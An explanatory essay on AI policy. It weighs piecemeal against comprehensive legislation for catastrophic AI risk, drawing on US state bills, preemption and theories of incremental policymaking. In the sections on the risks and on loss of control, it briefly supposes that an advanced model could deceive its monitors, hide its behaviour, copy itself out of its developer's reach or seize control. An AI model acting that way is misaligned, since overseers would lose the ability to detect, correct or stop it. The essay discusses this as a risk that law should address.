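# Piecemeal versus comprehensive legislation for managing risks from advanced AI

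## What do piecemeal and comprehensive mean, and what must a law on catastrophic AI risk do?

Piecemeal and comprehensive legislation are two ways for a government to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the piecemeal approach, a legislature passes separate laws at different times, each dealing with one harm, one sector or one duty. The resulting mix of laws across subjects and states is usually called a patchwork. In the comprehensive approach, the legislature passes a single statute that sets duties, names an enforcer and grants powers for a whole class of risk.

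The United States has mostly legislated piecemeal. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Most of these laws were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Members of Congress had introduced dozens more bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The European Union, by contrast, enacted a single AI Act in 2024.

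### Two ends of a scale

Few laws are entirely piecemeal or entirely comprehensive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes that state's new statute as comprehensive. The statute addresses several dangers and imposes several duties, but it applies only to developers of the very largest models and is the law of only one state.

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one: how many risks a law covers, how many agencies enforce it, whether it is state or federal, and whether it passes at once or in stages. The answers vary independently. Colorado's legislature passed an AI Act that covered decisions in housing, employment, health care and education, so the law was broad in subject but limited to one state. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress gradually extended the Food and Drug Administration's authority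 over the twentieth century to new kinds of drugs, medical devices and advertising, so a single agency came to enforce a long series of statutes.

The timing of legislation is also separate from how much it eventually covers. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of 2026, combines safety rules for the most advanced models with provisions on workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July 2026 the draft's two sponsors introduced the audit and transparency rules as a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A country could pass five statutes over ten years and end up with one regulator that has authority over every catastrophic AI risk. That would be piecemeal legislation with a comprehensive result, so objecting to the method would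 not mean objecting to the result.

A bill's size is also a poor guide to whether it is comprehensive. USAFacts' *Omnibus bill definition* describes an omnibus bill as one that combines multiple, often unrelated measures so that lawmakers can vote on them together. Congress uses omnibus bills mainly for spending. Of the 18 omnibus spending acts from fiscal years 2012 to 2024, 11 also included legislation unrelated to that year's spending (Aherne, *Omnibus Appropriations*). Bundling helps measures pass, but it doesn't make any of them thorough. The Great American AI Act draft is partly a bundle of this kind. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that it includes provisions from several existing bills, and on free speech it only orders a study.

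But a narrow law can be strong. The Illinois statute covers a few companies and one class of danger, yet it requires the large companies to undergo independent audits. Legislators in California and New York included a similar requirement in their own bills but later removed it.

### The risks, and what counts as catastrophic

The companies in question are frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It also supplies the definition of catastrophic risk that other states have largely copied. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute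 to either of two outcomes, in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

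Biological misuse worries legislators because a capable model might give an amateur the help that once required a specialist. The definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form, so the concern is what the model adds. Cyber misuse became harder to dismiss in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' wishes and evades their attempts to restrain it, for example by deceiving the staff or software that monitor it.

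Two further dangers are theft of a model and its use inside the company that developed it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its outputs, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, and rules that apply only once a product is on sale will miss that use. The three triggers in the Californian definition include neither theft nor internal use, but the statute addresses both through the duties it places on large developers. These developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, and they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

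The words "single incident" matter because a hundred separate AI-run thefts of $50 million each would cost $5 billion without any of them reaching the threshold. The Great American AI Act draft omits the phrase. Legislators also choose the number of victims. Earlier state bills set it at 100, while European rules on serious incidents start from harm to one person and also cover violations of fundamental rights. A high threshold keeps a law focused on catastrophic risk and keeps small companies out of its scope, but officials may never learn of warning signs that fall below it.

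### Seven things the law has to do

CSIS compared nine sets of rules as they stood in June 2026: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary company commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Four obligations appeared in all nine: a developer must write a safety framework, assess its models' risks, take measures to reduce them, and publish the framework, often with redactions. These obligations are useful, but they mostly cover what a company does and discloses about itself. The nine did not agree on harder matters such as outside audits and shutdown. A body of law adequate for the risks above would have to perform seven functions.

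1. Seeing what developers do. Officials can't act on dangers they never hear about. The usual tools are published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

2. Setting a safety standard. California requires large developers to write a safety plan and comply with it, but the company decides how strict the plan is. A duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, would let someone else judge whether the precautions were good enough. Senate negotiators wanted one in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

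3. Independent checking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead work on the EU code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework." The Great American AI Act draft would have large developers hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that assesses their safety practices, every six months.

4. Power to stop a model. An official needs authority to block a release, or to halt use that has already begun. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement, and CSIS found that the newer state bills had dropped it. The Senate negotiators' plan included a federal power to block unsafe models.

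5. Penalties. A fine has to be large enough to change a decision. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The Great American AI Act draft would treat each day of a violation as a new one, which could bring a year's total to $365 million.

6. Emergency response. California requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After that call, somebody needs the staff, the plans and the legal authority to contain the damage.

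7. Reach across borders. Stolen weights can leave the country in minutes, and a foreign developer may never set foot in Sacramento or Washington. The tools here include export controls, conditions on access to the domestic market, and agreements with other governments.

An old, narrow power can sometimes do one of these jobs very forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive was a stop order with international effect, and it needed no new AI statute. But export control only governs who can access a technology. It doesn't provide for audits or set a safety standard for the people who keep their access.

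The functions also depend on one another. A fine does little if the only offence is a missing document, and a power to stop a model is hard to use well when nobody outside the company has tested it. Congress could put all seven functions in one statute or spread them over several, but spreading them risks leaving unintended gaps between the laws.

### How a bill becomes law in the United States

In Congress, a broad bill can face more committees than a narrow one. In the House of Representatives, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and each committee may work only on its own portion. A bill on model audits, layoffs and schools must therefore satisfy several committees. The Senate typically sends a bill only to the committee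 for its predominant subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and each committee's chair decides which ones get attention. Both chambers must then pass identical text within the same two-year Congress. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then must start again.

A simple majority is usually not enough to pass a bill in the Senate. Opponents can filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a final vote, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and disagree about changing this rule, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). President Donald Trump had pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster the previous summer, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Budget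 measures, however, need only a simple majority. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws added it to a budget measure, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The president can veto whatever Congress passes. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and overrides are rare. For this reason, Independent Voter News judges in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) that even abolishing the 60-vote rule might change little before 2029. An AI bill therefore needs support from both parties and a president who will at least tolerate it. A broad bill gives opponents more to object to at each stage, but it also gives its sponsors more to bargain with.

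Passing a statute seldom settles its details. An agency with rulemaking power can write binding rules under the statute and revise them without going back to the legislature. New York's law on frontier models gives this power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California took a more cautious approach to defining which models its law covers. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature, which must pass an amendment for them to take effect. This difference could determine whether a statute still fits the models it governs, because AI capabilities change from month to month.

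### Floors and ceilings

Federal law can displace state law, and lawyers call this preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act, under which states may adopt, and have adopted, tighter pollution standards than the federal ones. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. Congress imposed one less than a month after Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food took effect, barring state labelling rules and replacing them with a far weaker national standard.

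Floors have been common in federal regulation and ceilings much rarer, according to the legal scholar William Buzbee (2009). In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), Buzbee argued that the two differ in kind. If Congress sets a floor too low, a state legislature or a court can still add protection. A ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time, so a mistaken or outdated rule stays until that institution corrects it. Defenders of ceilings reply that manufacturers can plan with confidence only when they face a single set of rules. This reply has some force for AI, since a developer trains one model for the whole country, but it assumes that the rules are adequate and will remain so.

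Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress displaced state laws, it usually put a federal rule in their place, and that it often divided authority with the states instead of taking all of it. When it overrode state rules on car emissions in 1967, for example, it let California seek a waiver to keep its own. Congress can also give a preemption clause a sunset, a date on which the clause expires. The Great American AI Act draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, but leave states free to regulate how people use the models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but still judges it "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state law.

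## When does making policy in small steps work, and when does it fail?

The best-known defence of making policy in small steps is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", a 1959 article by the American economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom. It had 8,431 citations on Google Scholar by March 2014 (Bendor 2015, *Incrementalism*). Incrementalism, the theory that grew out of it, is the view that governments mostly make policy by adjusting what already exists, and that they are usually right to do so. Critics soon pointed to kinds of problem for which this is bad advice, and some AI risks are of those kinds.

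### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom contrasted a root method of making decisions with a branch method. An official who uses the root method starts from first principles, ranks every value at stake, surveys all the possible policies, uses theory to predict the consequences of each, and picks the one that best serves the ranked values. An official who uses the branch method starts from the current policy and compares it with a few slightly different alternatives. Lindblom also called this "successive limited comparisons", because the official expects to repeat the process.

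Lindblom used inflation as an example. Under the root method, an official would have to decide in advance how much unemployment a given amount of price stability is worth, and how both compare with business profits and the protection of small savings. Lindblom thought nobody could answer such questions in the abstract. But an official can choose between two actual proposals, one of which offers slightly steadier prices and slightly fewer jobs, and ignore everything the two have in common. People who disagree about values can also agree on a proposal. Lindblom noted that liberals supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions.

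Lindblom admitted that this method leaves out a great deal, but he argued that no official works alone. Agencies, parties and interest groups each press their own concerns and react to one another, a process he called partisan mutual adjustment. In his view, every important interest has a "watchdog", so if one agency neglects an interest, another will defend it. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) traces the idea to Lindblom's training in economics, since a market also produces results that no participant planned.

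Lindblom gave four reasons why he thought small steps were wiser as well as more common. Officials learn from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. No step has to be final, so they don't need to make predictions beyond what anyone knows. They can test the predictions behind one step as they take the next. And a policymaker who works this way "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly".

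In 1979 Lindblom restated the theory in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", this time distinguishing small steps in politics from limited analysis. A government can study a problem at length and then change little, or make a huge change with hardly any study. He still thought complete analysis of a complex problem was impossible, so he argued that analysts should choose deliberately what to leave out. He also argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large reform, because small changes provoke less opposition.

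But he acknowledged that big changes were rare in the United States, partly because of the constitution's design and partly because of the power of business. He also conceded that the competition among interests he had praised in 1959 was weak on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth. This matters for AI because frontier developers can hire lobbyists, while the people who might die in a future engineered pandemic don't know who they are and have no trade association. A few charities, researchers and officials look out for them.

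### The critics and the replies

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that Lindblom's advice holds only under three conditions. Existing policy must be broadly satisfactory, and both the problem and the means of dealing with it must stay much the same over time. If any condition fails, Dror argued, small adjustments achieve nothing useful, and officials who dislike change can use the advice as a scientific-sounding excuse for inertia. Frontier AI does not clearly meet any of the conditions. When legislators first took up catastrophic risk, there was almost no policy to adjust, and both the models and the methods of testing them have kept changing since.

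Lindblom's defenders answer that Dror blamed the method for the faults of the people using it. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, agrees with them that incrementalism is not inherently conservative. For example, a legislature that passed one modest AI safety law every six months would be using Lindblom's method without being inert.

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other looks closely at whatever the first shows to be worth attention. He argued that governments should likewise make occasional fundamental decisions after a broad review, then fill in the details with small ones. He thought many small decisions make sense only as ways to prepare for or carry out a large one. Lindblom came to accept that the two approaches support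 each other, and Pal remarks that if incrementalism is always such a hybrid, little difference remains between it and its rival. A framework statute with detailed agency rules beneath it would satisfy Etzioni, and perhaps Lindblom too.

Paul Schulman raised an objection that is harder to reconcile with making policy in small steps. In a 1975 article on crewed space exploration, Schulman argued that some policies are indivisible, meaning they achieve nothing until they reach a minimum scale. For example, a Moon programme with half the budget it needs would not land anyone on the Moon. In a later book, Schulman argued that many public undertakings may fail because governments commit fewer political and organisational resources than the objective requires. The book also describes special hazards of very large programmes, so it does not recommend scale for its own sake.

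In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980), the political scientist Ian Lustick disputed the claim that small steps are the rational response to complexity. He set out four conditions that make the approach less useful and argued that all four are implicit in Lindblom's own logic. He used them to explain why some organisations in complex surroundings centralise and start to plan. In 1979, Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner had described two ways trial and error can mislead. Some systems have thresholds, so several small steps can look harmless before the next one causes a collapse. Others have sleeper effects, where the harm from a step appears years later, after officials have judged it a success and taken several more.

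Pal also doubts that small decisions are as easy to undo as Lindblom suggested. Lindblom gave the example of a traffic engineer who tries one-way streets to relieve congestion and can easily reverse the change. Pal argues that even small decisions acquire supporters, and anyone who wants to reverse them has to defeat those supporters. Easy reversal is also hard to reconcile with Lindblom's belief that small changes add up to large ones, since a change becomes harder to undo as others build on it. An AI audit rule, for example, would create an auditing industry with a reason to defend the rule, whether the rule was good or bad.

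Large reforms are also risky. According to the encyclopedia article *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, governments often end up carrying them out in small steps once public attention fades, and the reforms that last tend to follow long experience that has produced enough knowledge and agreement on values. Legislators have only a few years' experience with frontier AI. Bendor concludes that Lindblom's case against comprehensive analysis has held up well, but that Lindblom's incremental strategy has almost vanished as a distinct approach to policy. Its main components, such as searching near the current solution and adapting repeatedly, now flourish in computer science and operations research.

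### A test for catastrophic risks

Two of Lindblom's former assistants took on the hardest case for his theory. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked how a society can learn from its errors when one error could be ruinous. They identified four features of dangerous technologies that obstruct trial and error:

- A single trial may expose a whole region or the whole planet.
- Some damage is partly or wholly irreversible. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover.
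- Evidence comes late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.
- There may be too many hazards to watch. The United States had more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use.

They nevertheless found that the United States had avoided catastrophe from its civilian technologies, and they doubted that luck was the whole explanation. In five fields, including nuclear power and toxic chemicals, they saw regulators using parts of a more careful kind of trial and error: limiting the damage an error can do, assuming the worst at first, testing actively before harm occurs, setting priorities, and learning from experience. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a serious error that people survived and could learn from. It exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design, but the average dose to people living within 50 miles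 was under 1 per cent of their yearly background radiation.

Lindblom's argument and the objections to it imply three conditions that small steps must meet:

1. Feedback: officials learn that a step was inadequate in time to take another.
2. Recoverable errors: society can repair the damage that an inadequate step allows.
3. Partial value: an incomplete measure removes some of the risk.

A safety law that is too strict can lead to lost products and slower research, but the legislature can usually relax it, whereas a law that is too lax may allow an outbreak that nobody can undo. Small steps are therefore safer when the first rules are strict and later changes loosen them. The National Institutes of Health took this approach with recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another. It imposed tight containment rules in 1976 and loosened them in stages as experiments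 went on without known harm. It didn't need an act of Congress to do this because the rules were agency guidelines.

The AI risks in the Californian definition, together with theft and internal use, fare differently under these conditions.

Making policy in small steps works best for cyber misuse. Attacks are frequent, so defenders get constant feedback, and victims can restore most systems from backups. Each repaired vulnerability or restricted account removes some risk. The exception is an attack that brings down many hospitals or power stations at once, because people may die.

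Making policy in small steps is largely unsuited to preventing biological misuse, because officials may see no failed attempts before one succeeds, and nobody can recall a pathogen that spreads between people. Partial measures do have some value, because an amateur has to obtain materials, grow an organism and release it, and an obstacle at any stage may stop them. But requiring most sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers is much less useful if a determined buyer can find a seller that doesn't. Officials have to get their warnings from testing AI models before release, because waiting to learn from real attacks isn't safe.

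Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. Engineers can shut down a model that misbehaves on one company's servers and learn from the episode, so early errors may be visible and recoverable. A more capable model might hide its behaviour from the people who monitor it, and they would then learn very little from a year without visible incidents. It might also copy itself to machines that its developer cannot reach. Making policy in small steps can therefore work for this risk at lower levels of capability but may fail at higher ones, and nobody knows in advance where the change comes.

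Recovering from the theft of model weights is nearly impossible because the thief can make unlimited copies and the developer may not discover the theft for months. Security helps somewhat against criminals, who give up or choose an easier target, but it helps less against a foreign intelligence service that can keep looking for one weak point.

Outsiders can't observe a model that a company keeps for **internal use**, so without a reporting duty officials would learn of a problem only from a leak or a disaster. A narrow reporting law therefore removes a little risk and also provides the feedback that every later step relies on.

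The test also gives different results for different functions of a law. Reporting and whistleblower protection can easily be introduced in parts, because covering three of five developers is better than covering one. The power to stop a model is more like Schulman's space programme, because a single dangerous model from an exempt developer could cause the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

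### Catastrophe by accumulation

The arguments above assume that an AI catastrophe would be sudden, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper uses "decisive risk" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system abruptly seizes control or destroys humanity. Under "accumulative risk", smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure systems, mass surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption build up and reinforce one another. Each weakens a society's ability to cope with the rest, until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

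If Kasirzadeh is right, piecemeal legislation looks much better. Most of the component harms appear early, most can be repaired at first, and a law against any one of them makes society somewhat more resilient. Laws on deepfakes or consumer fraud would help prevent catastrophe, although hardly any legislators passed them for that reason. California's definition, which requires a single incident, would not cover this kind of danger.

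The argument rests on a scenario and on analogies with other complex systems, so it shows that the gradual route is possible but not how likely it is. Accumulation also ends at a threshold, which is where Goodin and Waldner warned that small steps mislead. An agency that watches only fraud and another that watches only power grids could both report tolerable conditions while the combination of their risks grew dangerous. Someone would still need to watch the whole system, as Etzioni proposed with his wide-angle camera. A society could also face both the gradual route and the sudden one.

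### Why legislatures often take no step at all

Lindblom assumed that a government could take its next step when it wanted to. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel showed in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why Congress often can't. A simplified version of his model uses only a line of 100 senators.

In a simple model of the Senate, senators are ranked by how much AI regulation they want, from senator 1, who wants the most, to senator 100, who wants the least. Policies are placed on the same scale, so that policy 30 is senator 30's favourite, and each senator votes for whichever policy is nearer to their own favourite. If current law is at 58, most senators want something stricter, but ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Even the smallest move, to 57, attracts only senators 1 to 57, and a move to 59 attracts only the 42 senators from 59 to 100, so neither side can change the law.

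A policy anywhere between the positions of senators 41 and 60 is stuck in the same way, because making it stricter requires senator 60's vote and loosening it requires senator 41's. If the president wants little regulation and will veto anything stricter, supporters need 67 votes to override, so the stuck range runs from senator 41 to senator 67. Krehbiel called this range the gridlock interval.

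When the current law lies outside the interval, the possible change grows with its distance from the interval. If the law sits at 68, senator 67 will accept nothing stricter than 66, so Congress can move it only 2 places. If it sits at 80, the same senator will accept anything down to about 54, so Congress can move it about 26 places in one vote. Krehbiel's model therefore predicts long periods of inaction with occasional changes of very different sizes, a pattern that the theory of punctuated equilibrium explains differently. The model places policy on a single line, but real AI bills can combine several issues. A senator who dislikes audits might vote for them in return for the preemption of state laws.

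A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder as veto players grow more numerous and their preferences move further apart. Adding one whose views fall between those of the existing players makes no difference. The US constitution alone creates three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. Britain comes close to having only one when the government has a disciplined majority in the House of Commons. Tsebelis also argued that frequent vetoes shift power to officials and judges, because a divided legislature struggles to overrule their reading of a statute.

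Lindblom's watchdogs make policymakers notice what they had missed by arguing, but an interest that also has a veto can stop them from acting on it. Lindblom also wrote in 1959 that the two main American parties agreed on fundamentals, which would have kept the veto players' positions close together. Pal thinks he exaggerated this consensus even for his own time. Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022), in *On democratic intelligence and failure*, object that the debate over incrementalism has lacked an analysis of how politics has been changing. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* suggests that polarised parties make possible a partisan form of incrementalism, with some advantages over the old one.

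For catastrophic risks, vetoes do the most damage when they block corrections to an existing law. Lindblom's method of making policy in small steps depends on a second law to fix the first, but the same people and institutions that could block the first can also block the second. Opponents who accepted a weak law to end a public argument have no reason to help strengthen it.

### How a law weakens without a vote

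A law can also lose its effect without being amended. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this policy drift in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. He found that few of the main social programmes had been cut outright, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced because jobs, families and health costs had changed. The federal minimum wage is a simple example of drift. Congress set it at $7.25 an hour from 2009, and for years afterwards inflation reduced what it could buy without any vote to lower it.

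Hacker's main point was that opponents who lack the votes to repeal a programme may still have enough to block updates to it, leaving it to become less effective as circumstances change. Vetoes make this drift likely because they protect a law's text but not its effect. Atkinson points out that drift differs from incrementalism because it results from steps that a legislature fails to take.

A statute on frontier AI can drift unusually fast. California's threshold, for example, is 10^26 computing operations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a developer could match the ability of a model at today's threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall outside the law, even though the law's text had not changed and the model posed the danger it was written to cover. Drift can also make a law too broad.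 If computing becomes cheap enough for ordinary companies to pass the threshold with harmless models, the law will cover more than legislators intended.

On Krehbiel's line, drift that weakens a law moves its effect towards senator 100. Once the effect leaves the gridlock interval, Congress can act. Delay in updating old-age pensions costs money and causes hardship, but later laws can partly make up for both. A biological weapon could cause harm before the law has drifted far enough for 67 senators to agree on a replacement.

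Legislators can reduce drift when they write the statute, for example by giving an agency rulemaking power, as New York did. A sunset clause instead makes a provision lapse if legislators do nothing, so the provision's supporters must assemble a majority to keep it. In the Great American AI Act draft, the preemption clause expires after three years, which puts that burden on supporters of preemption. A sunset on a safety duty puts the burden on the people who want the protection, and a single veto player can end the duty by refusing to renew it.

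## Why does policy sometimes change in a leap?

Vetoes can block changes to a policy for years, and then Congress may change it enormously in a single statute. Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two very minor adjustments to Social Security, the federal old-age pension, even though Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, and a larger scheme would have raised money that the wartime government badly needed. Then in August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 per cent and covered far more people. Within two years, real spending on the programme had grown by 71 per cent. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, use this history to argue that "gridlock" describes only half of American government. The obstacles that prevent small reforms can also make the eventual reform a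 large one.

Their argument is based on punctuated equilibrium, the theory that rare large changes interrupt long periods of small ones. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and took the name from a theory of evolution. They explain leaps mainly by what people in government are paying attention to, whereas Krehbiel's model explains them by where current law stands relative to what legislators want.

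### How a few people lose control of an issue

A president or a congressional leader can deal with only a handful of subjects at a time. Cairney (2011) writes in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* that focusing on one issue means ignoring 99 others. Governments cope by leaving most subjects to specialists: a few officials, the members of one or two committees, and the interest groups that know the field.

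Sometimes these specialists acquire what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Jurisdictional rules limit who takes part in decisions, and a shared idea of the policy, its "image", makes the arrangement seem right. Everyone else finds the subject too technical or too dull to get involved. If somebody objects, the insiders make a concession or rally their allies, and policy returns to roughly where it was. Baumgartner and Jones (2002), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this process, called negative feedback, to a thermostat, which turns up the heat when the temperature falls.

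Their best-known case is American nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created what an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a "virtual Government monopoly" of the technology. A new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the programme, and Congress let private companies in from 1954. In 1955 Americans were convinced that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter", according to *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's (1991) proposal for their book. Once public enthusiasm had set the direction of policy, attention moved elsewhere, and the details fell to the AEC, the industry and a few congressional committees. The AEC promoted nuclear power and, until 1975, was also the main federal agency protecting the public from it, according to Walker's (1997) history of its early years.

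From the late 1960s, some nuclear scientists, environmentalists and local activists raised safety concerns in public. Disagreement among the experts made it harder to treat nuclear power as a matter for experts alone, and during the 1970s negative press articles came to outnumber positive ones. Public attention shifted from jobs and cleaner air to safety, without anyone having to refute the old arguments.

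The opponents also found new venues, meaning other institutions with the power to decide, such as public hearings on plant licences. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs, because regulators could not settle how much risk society should accept. Judges applied a 1969 environmental statute to licences the AEC had already granted. More congressional committees took up nuclear power, and state and local governments used planning laws to delay construction.

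Each move made the next one easier, a process called positive feedback. Baumgartner and Jones trace this feedback to two habits. People copy one another, so a committee chair who sees a rival attracting attention with reactor safety may want to hold a hearing too. People also judge a complicated matter by one or two aspects at a time, so their opinion can reverse when their attention shifts from cost to danger, even if they have learned little new. According to Cairney, nobody commissioned a new nuclear plant in the three decades after 1977. The Three Mile Island accident came in 1979, so it reinforced a change that was already well advanced.

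A leap in policy can consist of many separate measures. Court rulings, planning decisions, licensing costs and nervous investors together ended the expansion of nuclear power, without a single decisive statute. A leap also doesn't always lead to stricter rules. The criticism that destroyed the nuclear monopoly came in a wave, as did the enthusiasm that had built it. A burst of attention to AI could produce a strict regulator, or an agency that sees its job as helping American developers win.

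The importance of venues also strengthens Buzbee's case against federal ceilings. Baumgartner and Jones point out that the states led American welfare reform, and that the tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, came mostly from legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general. If state action often restarts stalled national policy, a ceiling on state AI laws would close many of the venues where people could begin to replace a weak federal rule.

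### A worked model of friction

Attention alone doesn't produce a law. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen add institutional friction, the time, bargaining and votes needed to turn a demand into a decision. They write this as R = βS − C, where R is the response, S is the strength of the signal from the outside world, β is the benefit of acting on it, and C is the cost of acting. Government does not respond until βS exceeds C.

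Policy can change in a leap when unanswered demands pile up. Suppose events add 1 to 4 points of pressure for a stricter policy each year. While the accumulated pressure is below 10, officials make a housekeeping change worth 1 point. When it reaches 10, supporters can overcome the obstacles, and the legislature responds to all of the pressure at once.

| Year | New pressure | Accumulated pressure | Change in policy |
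|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

New pressure never exceeds 4 points in a year, but policy moves by 11 or 12 points in two of the years and by only 1 point in each of the other ten. Over the whole period, policy moves by 33 points, as much as the pressure, though most of the movement comes late. At the end of year 5, the law is 8 points behind what events require, and a catastrophe could happen in that year as easily as in any other.

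Raising the threshold makes leaps rarer and larger. If the legislature acts only at 20 points, the same pressures produce a single leap of 20, in year 11. Making the small steps larger postpones the leap. If officials make changes worth 2 points a year instead of 1, with the threshold back at 10, the first leap comes in year 10 instead of year 6, although the law stays closer to what events require in most of the years before the leap. Those who hold out for a comprehensive AI statute fear this kind of delay. But in the model, a narrow law relieves pressure without affecting the threshold. If passing one law makes the next easier to pass, the leap may come sooner.

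### The evidence from statutes and budgets

If friction works in this way, records of policy change should contain more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a normal distribution (the bell curve) would. Political scientists measure this with a statistic called kurtosis. They take the distance of each change from the average change, average the fourth powers of those distances, and divide by the square of the average squared distance. Using fourth powers gives rare, extreme values a lot of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In the worked example, the yearly pressures have a kurtosis of about 2.1 and the yearly policy changes about 4.3.

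Jones and colleagues compared 15 American datasets containing 305,486 observations. The data ranged from elections and the stock market, where a person's choice leads fairly directly to the result, to hearings, statutes and budgets, where the link is much less direct.

| What changed | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in House elections | 3.7 |
| Votes in presidential elections | 5.9 |
| Share prices, Dow Jones index | 7.6 |
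| Presidents' executive orders, by subject | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* political stories, by subject | 10.2 |
| Statutes, by subject | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings, by subject | 28.4 |
| House hearings, by subject | 29.3 |
| Total federal spending, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
| Spending authority, by programme area, 1947–2000 | 85.3 |

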